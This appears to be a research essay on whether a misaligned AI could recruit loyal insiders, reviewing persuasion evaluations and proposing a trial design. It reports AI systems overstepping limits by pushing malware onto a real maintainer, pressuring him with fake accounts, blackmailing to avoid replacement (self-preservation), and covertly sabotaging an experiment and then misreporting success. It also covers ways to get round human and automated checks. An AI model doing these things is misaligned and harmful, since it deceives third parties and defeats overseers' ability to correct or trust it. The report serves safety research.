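When the risks are linked, the company is less likely to have any loyal insider, but if it has one, it probably has several. In the moderately linked case, the chance of at least two is more than three times as high as if the risks were independent, and adding a second approver removes only about a third of the risk. In the strongly linked case, adding a second or even a third approver removes almost none of it. In that case, the model would typically have won over about 20 people.

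Giving fewer people access helps in the first two cases. Cutting the number from 200 to 20 lowers the chance of at least two loyal insiders from 1.7 to 0.02 percent under independence, and from 6.0 to about 0.2 percent in the moderately linked case.

A shared model could also coordinate insiders, a problem the table leaves out. Spies inside the same organisation often don't know about each other, but a model that had won over two employees could suggest that one ask the other for approval. However, because every approach comes from the same model, a single honest report could expose all of them.

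Nobody knows whether 0.1 percent is near the true figure. If it were one in 100,000, the chance of at least one loyal insider among the 200 would be only 0.2 percent. The comparison between the rows is therefore more informative than any number in them.

### Pressure on a real maintainer

For any of this to happen, a misaligned model would have to try to win an insider's loyalty. The clearest real case of a model trying to influence people without instructions to do so comes from tests that AISI halted in July 2026. AISI had asked seven models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, over 122 runs. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions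 that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to get into the network by the permitted means. It noticed that a machine there was contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model then searched GitHub for a project it believed the machine downloaded software from, and found one whose developers had no connection to the test. It submitted malicious code to that project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving it.

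SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* describes how a bystander, University of Texas at Dallas student Sinan Can Demir, helped to stop the attack by warning the maintainer that the code was malicious. The model altered the code, argued with Demir in public and claimed that the harmful part was left over from private testing. A second fake account then posted that it had reviewed the change and found it useful. Demir later told Reuters that the two accounts had made him start to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with Claude's help and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

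The second account resembles those that pressed the maintainer of xz Utils, but Jia Tan had done about two years of useful work on that project. Mythos 5's unsanctioned behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July at most. It relied on insistence and the appearance of agreement, and offered the maintainer it was dealing with neither friendship nor a record of reliability.

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses in October, and Constantin quotes Anthropic calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment". In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had often described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. To test whether this belief explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They paused the run just before the model submitted the code and edited the model's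 summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test or that the internet was real.

With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts, although when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that its reasoning favoured whatever conclusion let it finish the task. For instance, it took instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project's files as a sign that the maintainer was fake, although many human programmers keep such files.

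The same researchers then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved third party in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and the other six in 0 to 8 percent. One of the stages they tracked was influencing a human reviewer, which Claude Opus 4.8 did in 6 percent of its runs. It created a fake identity in 27 percent, though many of its runs ended early because it had filled its working memory.

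Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and they may have behaved better because of that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs its reasoning stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

AISI's setup also contributed to the original incident. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the model to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but it behaved the same way in some runs where the instructions were correct. UK AISI reports that the model was never told to deceive anyone and was always trying to solve the problem it had been given. So a difficult task may be enough to make a model start trying to influence people who stand in its way, even if it has no larger plan.

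### Blackmail, and the missing evidence of patience

In an earlier set of experiments in 2025, Anthropic gave each of 16 leading models the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. The assistant had a goal, such as promoting American interests, and learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a model that had the opposite goal. The emails also showed that the executive was having an affair. When the models faced both replacement and a conflict of goals, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent, GPT-4o in 15 percent and Qwen3-235B in 9 percent. No model blackmailed him when there was neither a threat to the model nor a conflict of goals.

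The researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only option. They implied that colleagues had already tried to change the executive's mind, and that nobody who could overrule him could be reached. The rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, where it could ask instead. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the behaviour, according to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026).

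In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed its options seven minutes before the planned shutdown. One was to email the executive and suggest discussing the matter. The model judged this professional but unlikely to succeed, and noted that there wasn't enough time for it. It chose blackmail instead. Seven minutes is too little time for a model to form a friendship, and four days is not much better.

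Lynch and colleagues also mention a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a change submitted by an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This was another case of coercion, and the agent had no history with the maintainer.

These cases are good evidence that some models will improperly pressure a person who stands between them and a goal, but weak evidence about whether a model would patiently build a bond for the same purpose, because the models had neither the time nor an existing relationship to use. The patient approach would also be much harder to detect, since a fake account or a threat stands out in a transcript, while eight months of kindness looks like good service. To show that the kindness was a means to an end, an investigator would need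 to find the end, perhaps in the model's private reasoning or in a later request.

The summer 2026 simulations come somewhat closer, because Lynch and colleagues found models coaching people to break a rule by disclosing confidential information. The scenarios were fictional, so they show what the models tried but not what real people would have done. In the romance-baiting test, a model befriended people for a week before making a request, but the researchers had instructed it to, so the test is evidence of capability rather than propensity.

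There are reasons to expect both more and less of this behaviour in future. Anthropic believes its models' tendency to blackmail came from the text they first learned from, and that later training failed to remove it. That text presumably also contains many stories of spies and swindlers who slowly win people's confidence. However, a plan that takes months needs continuity between conversations. In the July incident, one agent created a crude form of continuity by leaving public messages on GitHub that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. A relationship is much harder to pass on than an account, but a model that can read its earlier conversations with the engineer would already have most of what it needed to continue the relationship.

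### Would a capable AI bother?

The strongest objection to treating relationship-forming skill as a serious danger in a misaligned model is that a capable AI would seem to have easier routes to theft and sabotage than friendship. It can take the files without the engineer's help if it can break into computers, and it can hide a flaw in the company's code if it writes most of that code. Neither method requires eight months of conversation with someone who might report it, and both become easier as models get better at programming.

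Recent events support this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models used technical means to gain unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Mythos 5 also began by attacking the network and turned to a human only when that failed.

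A simulated case from Lynch and colleagues is a clearer example because the model already had a relationship with its team. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent that had worked on a fictional safety project for two months and had become the team's informal technical lead. In the scenario's history, it had twice objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project lead had restricted its right to post on the subject. It could have kept trying to persuade colleagues, but it secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would run without having any effect, then reported that the run had completed successfully. It covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Ten of the other models never did so in 200 runs.

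The usual reply is that people remain the check on these technical routes. Mythos 5 could write the malicious code, but a human maintainer had to accept it. Gemini replaced the file, but admitted it when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved version. If she had trusted Gemini enough not to ask, her team would have deployed the model believing that the experiment had worked. UK AISI came to a similar conclusion about its own incident, saying that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

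A loyal insider is therefore useful to a model that hacks or writes flawed code, because she might otherwise catch it. She only has to approve the change without reading it closely, or believe the report, and can help without stealing anything herself. This takes far less loyalty than the engineer's favour, perhaps no more than ordinary trust, and there is much better evidence that AI can win people's trust than that it can get them to make sacrifices. Demir had no bond with the fake accounts, yet a second opinion from a stranger was enough to make him hesitate.

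The reply has limits, since people are not the only check. Demir relied on an isolated computer and another AI model as well as his own judgement, and companies increasingly use AI to review code and monitor other models. If automated systems did all of the checking, a misaligned model would gain very little by winning over the staff. But they do not yet do all of it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitor would probably have missed the behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

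The objection holds against the idea that a misaligned model would try friendship first. On the evidence so far, it would try a technical route, and if a person blocked that route, it would use whatever pressure was quick. Relationship-forming skill would matter mainly where technical defences were strong and a few people made the final decisions. Good security tends to create these conditions. A company that locks down its servers and cuts the number of approvers from 200 to 20 makes hacking harder and recruitment less likely, but it also makes each of the 20 worth more effort to recruit.

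An outside state may already have skilled hackers, and it can run them alongside an AI that befriends employees, using whichever works. States with excellent hackers still recruit human spies, which suggests that hacking has not made insiders unnecessary.

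## What current evaluations of persuasion and manipulation measure

Developers already test new models for persuasion and manipulation, and they publish some of the results in the system cards or model cards that accompany a release. Most of these tests measure whether a model can change a stranger's mind in a few minutes, or whether it is willing to try. None of the tests described here gives people time to grow attached to the model before it asks them for something.

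### A word game between two models

Shevlane and colleagues described an early test in which a model had to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. OpenAI's MakeMeSay is a similar game between two models. The attacker tries to get the defender to say a codeword that the attacker may not use itself. The attacker loses if the defender guesses the codeword or still hasn't said it after 15 turns.

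xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes only one test of harmful manipulation, MakeMeSay. Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, while Grok 4 had won 13 percent. Because Grok 4.20 did badly on "a particularly simple manipulation benchmark", xAI concluded that it posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

That conclusion holds only if the game is an easy version of the skill that matters. People who are bad at party games can be very good at making friends. The score may also reflect willingness more than ability. Grok 4.20 beat Grok 4 on seven of the eight other capability tests that xAI reported, so its lower score here is odd. It also lied less on a test that pressures models to lie, in 27 percent of cases compared with 43 percent for Grok 4. A model that is more inclined to be honest may play a game of deception badly, and it might still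 have the skill if someone trained that inclination out of it.

The system card describes the danger as large-scale disinformation and damage to how a society forms its beliefs, neither of which would result from a model winning over one engineer.

### Whether a model is willing to persuade

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tests willingness separately. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval, introduced in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, measures whether a model tries to persuade someone when instructed to, regardless of the effect. The topics include conspiracy theories and terrorism. When the researchers instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to persuade a user to join ISIS, it wrote arguments that were both empathic and coercive.

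*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models all attempted persuasion nearly every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on plainly harmful ones. Developers have since moved in different directions. The paper found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade on extreme topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade, without being tricked into it.

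These results bear on misuse, because an outsider who wants to use an AI as a recruiter needs a model that will comply. But a model can refuse only what it recognises as harmful. A request to be a good friend to a tired engineer doesn't raise an extreme topic, and months of messages could pass before one looked suspicious. The FAR.AI researchers also found that attackers could get around existing safeguards, for instance by training the model further.

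Shanghai AI Lab also tests for this kind of risk. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of critical risk, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. The underlying framework considers where a model is deployed and who poses the threat, as well as what the model can do. That approach suits the insider problem, since the same friendly assistant is much more dangerous in the engineer's office than in a travel agency.

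### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments on whether a model can influence people, which word games and counts of attempts do not show. The experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India on the topics of public policy, investment and health supplements.

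Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they supported a policy or how they would divide a sum between a steady fund and a risky one. About a third then read a set of flip cards, while the rest discussed the subject with the model for at least five exchanges. Both the cards and the model favoured one side, so the experiments compare one-sided conversation with one-sided reading. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it.

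The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation, with one of two kinds of instructions. Under explicit steering, they told it to pursue the goal with particular manipulative tactics. Under non-explicit steering, they specified no tactics and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The model in this second condition is more like a company's sales assistant, whose instructions can look harmless.

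The actions involved small stakes. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition anonymously and donate part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group. In the investment experiments, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a smaller bonus on their chosen strategy. In the health experiments, they could ask to see a health adviser and exchange part of their bonus for a few days' supply of a supplement. The researchers had made up the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

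They reported the effects as odds ratios:

odds ratio = (changed ÷ unchanged, among people who talked to the model) ÷ (changed ÷ unchanged, among people who read the cards)

An odds ratio of 1 means that the model did no better than the cards. The largest odds ratio, 4.76, came from investors who started out neutral or already leaning towards the fund that the model promoted. Of the 644 who talked to the explicitly steered model, 316 (49 percent) moved at least half of the remaining distance towards putting everything into that fund, compared with 99 of the 588 (17 percent) who read cards. The shift was therefore about three times as common with the model. The odds ratio is higher than that because odds ratios exaggerate the difference when an outcome is fairly common.

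In each cell of the table, the first figure is for explicit steering and the second is for non-explicit steering. A dagger marks a difference from the cards that could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Public policy | Investment | Supplements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion became much stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04† / 0.73 |
| Opinion changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79† |
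| Signed the petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20† / 1.16† | 1.07† / 1.05† |
| Gave up or staked bonus money | 1.25† / 1.25† | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16† / 1.02† |

Opinions changed more than behaviour did, and the actions that changed were easy ones. Talking to the explicitly steered model raised the share of people who staked their investment bonus from 52 to 62 percent, but those people hoped to make money. Donating to a campaign is closer to a sacrifice, and the share who donated rose from 12.1 to 14.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance even with about 1,200 people in each group. This is some evidence that people will take a model's advice about their own interests, but hardly any that they will give something up because of it. Even the donors were supporting a view they held themselves rather than doing something for the model.

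In the supplement experiments, by contrast, people who talked to the non-explicitly steered model were less likely to become surer of their choice than people who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about health made it dull, and participants rated it as less engaging, less helpful and more repetitive than in the other experiments. The low ratios are also partly due to the cards, which were more persuasive than those in the other experiments, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews by people who had tried the products.

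One item in the closing questionnaire comes close to measuring trust. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, whether the chatbot's main priority had been to help them make the best decision for themselves. Investors who had talked to the explicitly steered model gave it an average of 3.82, although it had been instructed to push one fund by manipulative means. Many of them apparently misjudged its aim after a short conversation. The average was only 2.99 in the health experiments, where the model also influenced people least. This pattern only hints that trust and influence go together, because the experiments covered just three topics and used different cards for each.

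Results also differed by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants usually had similar results. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act, even though fewer of them had become much surer of their opinion. As in the petition experiments described earlier, changes in opinion predicted action poorly. However, these comparisons pool everyone in a country, including people who only read cards, so they may show that some populations are more willing to sign and spend in general, rather than that the model influenced them more.

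### Counting manipulative tactics

The researchers also measured how often the model used eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or disparaging another group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Another language model searched the policy conversations for these cues and found at least one in 30.3 percent of the tested model's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. The second figure shows that a model with a goal will sometimes manipulate people without being instructed to, even when it has been told not to deceive them.

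Using the cues more than three times as often did not make the model clearly more effective. On policy, the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers need to measure propensity and efficacy separately, because neither reliably predicts the other. A developer that halved its model's rate of manipulative cues could not assume the model was any less persuasive.

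People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt only when someone was already resisting. Still, disparagement and doubt fit the history of recruitment better than fear and guilt do. An intelligence officer who wants an agent to see him as the only person who understands her has reason to encourage her doubts about her colleagues. An assistant that agreed a little too readily with the engineer's complaints about her manager would be doing something similar.

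Counting the cues is difficult. The model that did the counting was right 95 percent of the time on clear examples labelled by outside experts, but it agreed with two human raters only 57 percent of the time on borderline cases. Experts who looked at a small sample of the borderline cases did not agree much with either the model or ordinary people, though they agreed slightly more with the model. If specialists cannot agree on whether a single sentence appeals to guilt, they will probably find it harder still to say when eight months of kindness became manipulation.

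### What simulated users miss

Testing on people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second model play the user. Akbulut and colleagues tested with both real people and simulated users. With simulated users, 64.5 percent of replies contained a manipulative cue under explicit steering and 22.3 percent under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with real people.

The researchers attribute this gap mainly to differences in how real and simulated participants converse. They gave each simulated user only two traits, a level of expertise and a level of resistance, and told some to challenge the model's suggestions. Real participants may have argued less, giving the model less reason to apply pressure. The researchers could also give the model more aggressive instructions when no real person would read the result, which may explain part of the gap.

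Simulated users are still useful for finding out what a model tends to do, and they let researchers run conversations that would be unethical with people. They provide much weaker evidence about how the model affects people. A model playing a lonely engineer can write that it would do anything for its assistant, but it has no job to lose, no evening it could spend on something else, and no time between sessions in which to miss the assistant. Nothing it does requires a sacrifice, whereas participants in the British trial used their own time to say goodbye.

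The word game has the same weakness. Grok 3 Mini was unlikely to say the codeword because it had become fond of its opponent.

### How successive Gemini models have scored

Google uses a smaller version of these experiments to decide whether a new model needs extra safeguards. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test in which 610 people in the UK either talked to a model or read flashcards, then had the chance to donate money or sign a petition. The models had instructions to persuade and a list of manipulative techniques they could use.

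Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without those instructions. Both models outperformed the flashcards on most measures, but the newer one was not significantly more effective. The results were well below Google's alert threshold for harmful manipulation. Outside testers tried about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies.

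A test of this size can miss effects that matter. Google compared 421 people who had talked to a model with 189 who had read cards. If 12 percent of the card readers had donated, about 18 percent of those who had talked to the model would have had to donate for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The test could therefore miss a 50 percent increase in the donation rate. Finding no significant difference between two models, each tested on a few hundred people, is weak evidence that they are equally persuasive.

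In February 2026, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reported a highest odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. But the larger study by Akbulut and colleagues had found an odds ratio of 4.76 for Gemini 3 Pro when people discussed investments. A model's measured persuasiveness can vary with the topic and the people it talks to, so developers can learn little from a single score about topics they did not test.

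Developers also have to decide which of their models to test. In its August 2026 model card for the Gemini 3.5 audio models, which translate and transcribe speech, Google DeepMind (2026) relied on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash because they were its most generally capable models. Neither had reached any of the company's capability thresholds. This approach is sensible for hacking or biology, where a weaker model is unlikely to do what a stronger one can't, but it is less safe for relationships. The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o wanted it over a newer and more capable replacement, and many of them missed the older model's manner.

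Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has a long section on harmful manipulation that includes testing by outside groups. Like the International AI Safety Report, it places manipulation under misuse and covers loss of control in a separate chapter. A misaligned model that won over its own overseers would belong in both chapters, but it could easily go without proper examination in either.

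Google's misalignment tests on Gemini 3 Pro measured stealth, the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness, the ability to work out and use details of its own circumstances. In one stealth test, the model played a customer support agent that could work faster by breaking rules if occasional automated checks did not catch it. Gemini 3 Pro passed one of four stealth tests and three of eleven situational awareness tests. A model that is bad at evading automated checks could still be good at getting a human checker to like it.

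### Tests that come closer to bonding

Some tests measure behaviour that helps a bond form, though developers seldom count them as tests of manipulation. xAI, for example, lists sycophancy under loss of control. In one test, its researchers take a real user's question, such as what to make of UFO sightings, and write two versions in which the user holds opposite beliefs. Grok 4.20 gave the two versions substantially different answers in 35 percent of pairs, about the same as Grok 4. In test scenarios where users had persistent delusions, Grok 4.20 endorsed the delusions 2 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for Grok 4.1.

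These results are relevant because warmth and agreement tend to go together, as they did in the British trial. The figure for delusions is also relevant to the fear that an AI could influence an insider by making her ill. However, a model can seem like a loyal friend while often disagreeing, and many people trust a friend more after an honest argument.

Other researchers have turned features of companion apps into benchmarks, standard sets of test cases that anyone can run on a new model. Akbulut and colleagues' review of earlier work describes DarkBench, which tests for manipulative design patterns, including tactics for keeping users from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues audited six companion apps for such tactics when users say goodbye, and Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models for relationship-seeking behaviour. Of the tests that researchers can easily run on many models, these come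 closest to measuring bonding.

These evaluations all count what a model does but don't measure how people respond. A benchmark that gave higher scores for more relationship-seeking behavior would rank a gushing model as the most dangerous, even though people in the British trial became more attached to a moderately warm one.

### What the tests leave out

If a developer ran every test described above on the engineer's assistant and all the results were reassuring, the developer would learn that the assistant was bad at a word game, refused to recruit terrorists, seldom flattered users, and was no better than earlier models at changing strangers' opinions about policy. The developer would still have no estimate of how likely the engineer was to approve the transfer.

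The most obvious gap in these evaluations is their short duration. Participants in Google DeepMind's experiments talked to the model once and could finish the task in five exchanges. The British trial found that some effects appear only after repeated exposure. Google DeepMind's experiments therefore could not have detected the influence of a bond that takes weeks to form.

The list of cues also has a gap, since none of the eight is a way of forming a bond. An assistant that remembered the engineer's bad week, told her it looked forward to their talks and never applied any pressure would get a perfect score, because Akbulut and colleagues' definition of manipulation excludes an honest request from a friend. Their measure of efficacy is broader and counts any change in belief or behaviour, whatever the cause. It could capture the influence of a bond if the study lasted long enough for one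 to form.

Developers might make this problem worse by relying on the cues. A model trained to avoid guilt, fear and false urgency would lose some of its cruder methods, though appeals to fear and guilt already seem to be associated with failure. Any remaining influence would have to come through channels that nobody was counting, such as a friendly manner. No experiment has shown this happening, but it is a familiar result of training towards an imperfect measure.

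The outcomes are even less like the engineer's case. No participant broke a rule, deceived a colleague or risked a job. They could lose at most a few pounds, and much of what they did with the money was meant to benefit themselves. They had no duty to anyone that they could have betrayed at the model's request. Someone deciding whether to donate can give only 10 percent of a bonus, but the engineer must either approve the transfer or refuse it, and she knows that approving it could end her career.

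The participants were also people who take online studies for money. Among 10,101 of them, a few unusually susceptible people would barely change an odds ratio. An engineer at an AI company may be harder to persuade than the average participant, because she knows what models are and has had security training, or easier, because she has used one all day for eight months.

Existing tests may work as rough proxies for relationship-forming skill, but the evidence gives little support for relying on them. In political persuasion, supplying facts worked better than rapport. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the effect on people choosing a fund did not predict the effect on people choosing a sleeping tablet. If results do not carry over between two consumer decisions made at a computer under similar conditions, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to loyalty. Still, a model that reads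 people well enough to change their opinions may also read them well enough to befriend them, and a developer could reasonably worry more about a model that did well on every test.

Some of these gaps exist for good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically cause participants real harm, so they used mild losses as an indicator of worse ones. They suggest future tests on mental health, companionship and romance. Tests in any of these areas would bring researchers much closer to measuring attachment, but would not show what an attached person does when the model prompts her to break a rule at work.

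## How relationship-forming skill could be tested

To estimate how likely the engineer is to approve the transfer, researchers would have to give people time to bond with a model, put them in a job with rules, and have the model ask them to break one. Nobody has run such a trial, but the design proposed below combines methods that researchers have already used separately. The bonding period is the slowest part. It is feasible, since about 90 percent of the people who signed up for a month of daily conversations in a study by Kirk and colleagues finished it.

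### A month in a simulated workplace

In the proposed trial, participants work online for a fictional company for half an hour every weekday for four weeks. Like the engineer, they approve or reject file transfers after running a list of checks. Each has a partner who helps by text and is happy to talk about anything else. Random assignment decides which of four partners a participant gets:

- a model with instructions to win the participant's trust and affection
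- the same model in its default form, which shows how much bonding happens when nobody asks for it
- the same model with instructions to be helpful but formal and distant
- a skilled human with the same instructions as the bond-building model

Participants know whether their partner is an AI, as the engineer does. On the last day, every partner uses the same words to ask the participant to approve one file transfer without the checks and not tell the supervisor. The file is harmless. In the romance-baiting test by Gressel and colleagues, the human and the AI asked people to install different apps, so identical requests would remove one alternative explanation for any difference in compliance.

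Participants must also have something to lose by breaking the rule. They expect a £40 bonus, which they lose under the company's rules if an audit catches them skipping the checks. The researchers pay everyone in full afterwards, but participants don't know that when they decide whether to skip them.

The main comparison, between the bond-building model and the formal one, will probably understate the effect of a bond, because in the British trial separation distress rose even among people who talked to cold models. The researchers could therefore have an unfamiliar assistant make the request to half the people in each group. If people agreed to the unfamiliar assistant's request just as often, the bond would not explain their behaviour. This would roughly double the size of the trial.

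Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to measure how much AI adds to a person's ability to cause harm, which they call uplift. They recommend testing people without AI, the AI alone, and people working with the AI, then calculating a ratio:

uplift = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

In the misuse case, the relevant ability is the recruiter's, so measuring uplift would require a fifth group, whose partner is a skilled human with the model's help. If skilled humans alone persuaded 5 percent of participants to break the rule, and skilled humans with the model persuaded 10 percent, uplift would be a factor of 2. For a misaligned AI acting by itself, the result for the model alone is more relevant.

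Trials of AI have some problems that older trials did not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a developer may update the model halfway through a study, and that people in a comparison group may use AI without permission. For example, a participant given the formal assistant at work might confide in ChatGPT every evening. Researchers can fix the model version and ask about outside use, but they can't realistically forbid outside use for a month.

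### Four separate outcomes

The trial measures attachment, disclosure of a secret, rule-breaking and concealment separately, because a person may show one without the others. For example, someone might approve the transfer out of politeness and then report it.

Researchers can measure attachment with the weekly questions and the optional goodbye from the British trial. They should ask the questions before the request, because the request might change how people feel about their partner. Kirk and colleagues also had participants discuss donating part of a £5 bonus to charity each week, but left the results of their influence tasks for a separate paper. Those data could show whether people who grow attached to a model also give up more money after talking to it.

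A test of disclosure needs a secret that participants have a duty to keep. On the first day, the company gives each participant the code name of an unreleased product and asks them to tell nobody, including the assistant. The partner asks about it in the third week. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan and Such, 2025), a randomised trial with 502 participants, is a partial precedent. Chatbots instructed to extract personal information got significantly more of it than ordinary chatbots did. Social strategies were the most effective, and they also kept participants' sense of risk low. But the participants were revealing their own information, which they had every right to do.

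The closest precedent for testing rule-breaking is a six-hour workplace game in which teams investigated organised crime. *Developing an ‘Insider Language Index’ as a composite measure* (Martlew, Ball and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers secretly approached one person in each of nine teams and offered an extra £20 for information. They first asked for material the person needed anyway, then for a team database the person couldn't access directly, and finally for another team's database. The game shows how to stage a betrayal, but because the organisers chose the insiders at random and paid them to play the part, it doesn't measure how many people would choose to betray their team.

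The same game also tested concealment. After the organisers announced a security breach, experienced police interviewers questioned all 54 players, including the insiders, who had an incentive to lie. During questioning, the interviewers looked at a record of each player's activity on the system.

In the proposed trial, a supervisor asks everyone whether they ran all the checks. Participants who skipped some might lie to keep their £40 bonus. The supervisor could remove that motive by promising that anyone who admits skipping checks will keep the bonus. The supervisor would also say that the company will replace any assistant that encouraged rule-breaking. Participants who still lie have little to gain except preventing the assistant's replacement, though some might lie out of embarrassment.

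### How many people the trial needs

The number of participants depends mainly on how often people break the rule without a bond. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares who break the rule without and with the bond. z₁ depends on the significance level, the risk researchers accept of finding a difference when none exists, and is 1.96 at the 5 percent level. z₂ depends on power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, and is 0.84 at 80 percent power.

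For a rise from 5 to 10 percent, this gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 430

Many researchers use 80 percent power and a 5 percent significance level, but experts on AI trials argue for stricter standards. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95 percent power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The guidelines for AI trials set the significance level at 0.5 percent for new causal claims, to avoid announcing effects that aren't real. The table shows how many people each group needs under each standard.

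| Rise in rule-breaking | 80% power, 5% significance | 95% power, 5% significance | 80% power, 0.5% significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 710 | 730 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 3,800 | 3,900 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 38,900 | 39,900 |

Meeting the usual standard with four groups of 430 would require about 1,900 people to sign up, assuming they dropped out at the British trial's rate. That is slightly fewer than the British trial enrolled. Paying each person for ten hours at £12 an hour, the rate Kirk and colleagues paid, would cost about £230,000 before bonuses. Detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent would take about 105,000 people and £12.6 million.

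The skilled humans are harder to scale. If each participant talks to their partner for 15 minutes a day, one skilled person working six hours a day could talk to 24 participants. The trial would need 18 skilled people to cover 430 participants, and nearly 1,000 to cover 23,500. Some of the 18 would be more likeable than others, so participants who shared a partner would have similar results, and the group of participants would need to be larger than the formula gives.

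Past studies of uplift have been much smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list public studies of AI help with tasks such as planning a biological attack. Among those that report their numbers, the smallest had 8 people per group, and one OpenAI study had 25. A trial with 25 people per group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in rule-breaking only if the rate went from 5 percent to about a third.

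Vaccaro and colleagues suggest sizing a trial to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give fivefold uplift as an example. A trial with about 470 people per group has 95 percent power to detect a rise from 1 to 5 percent, but it would detect a doubling from 1 to 2 percent only about one time in four. Whether that detection rate is acceptable depends on how many insiders the model will talk to.

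They also warn against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. To support a claim of safety, researchers have to show that any effect is smaller than a limit they set in advance. If the true effect were zero and 5 percent of people in each group broke the rule, ruling out a rise of 2 percentage points would take roughly 1,500 people per group. Supporting a claim of safety can therefore require a larger trial than detecting a large effect.

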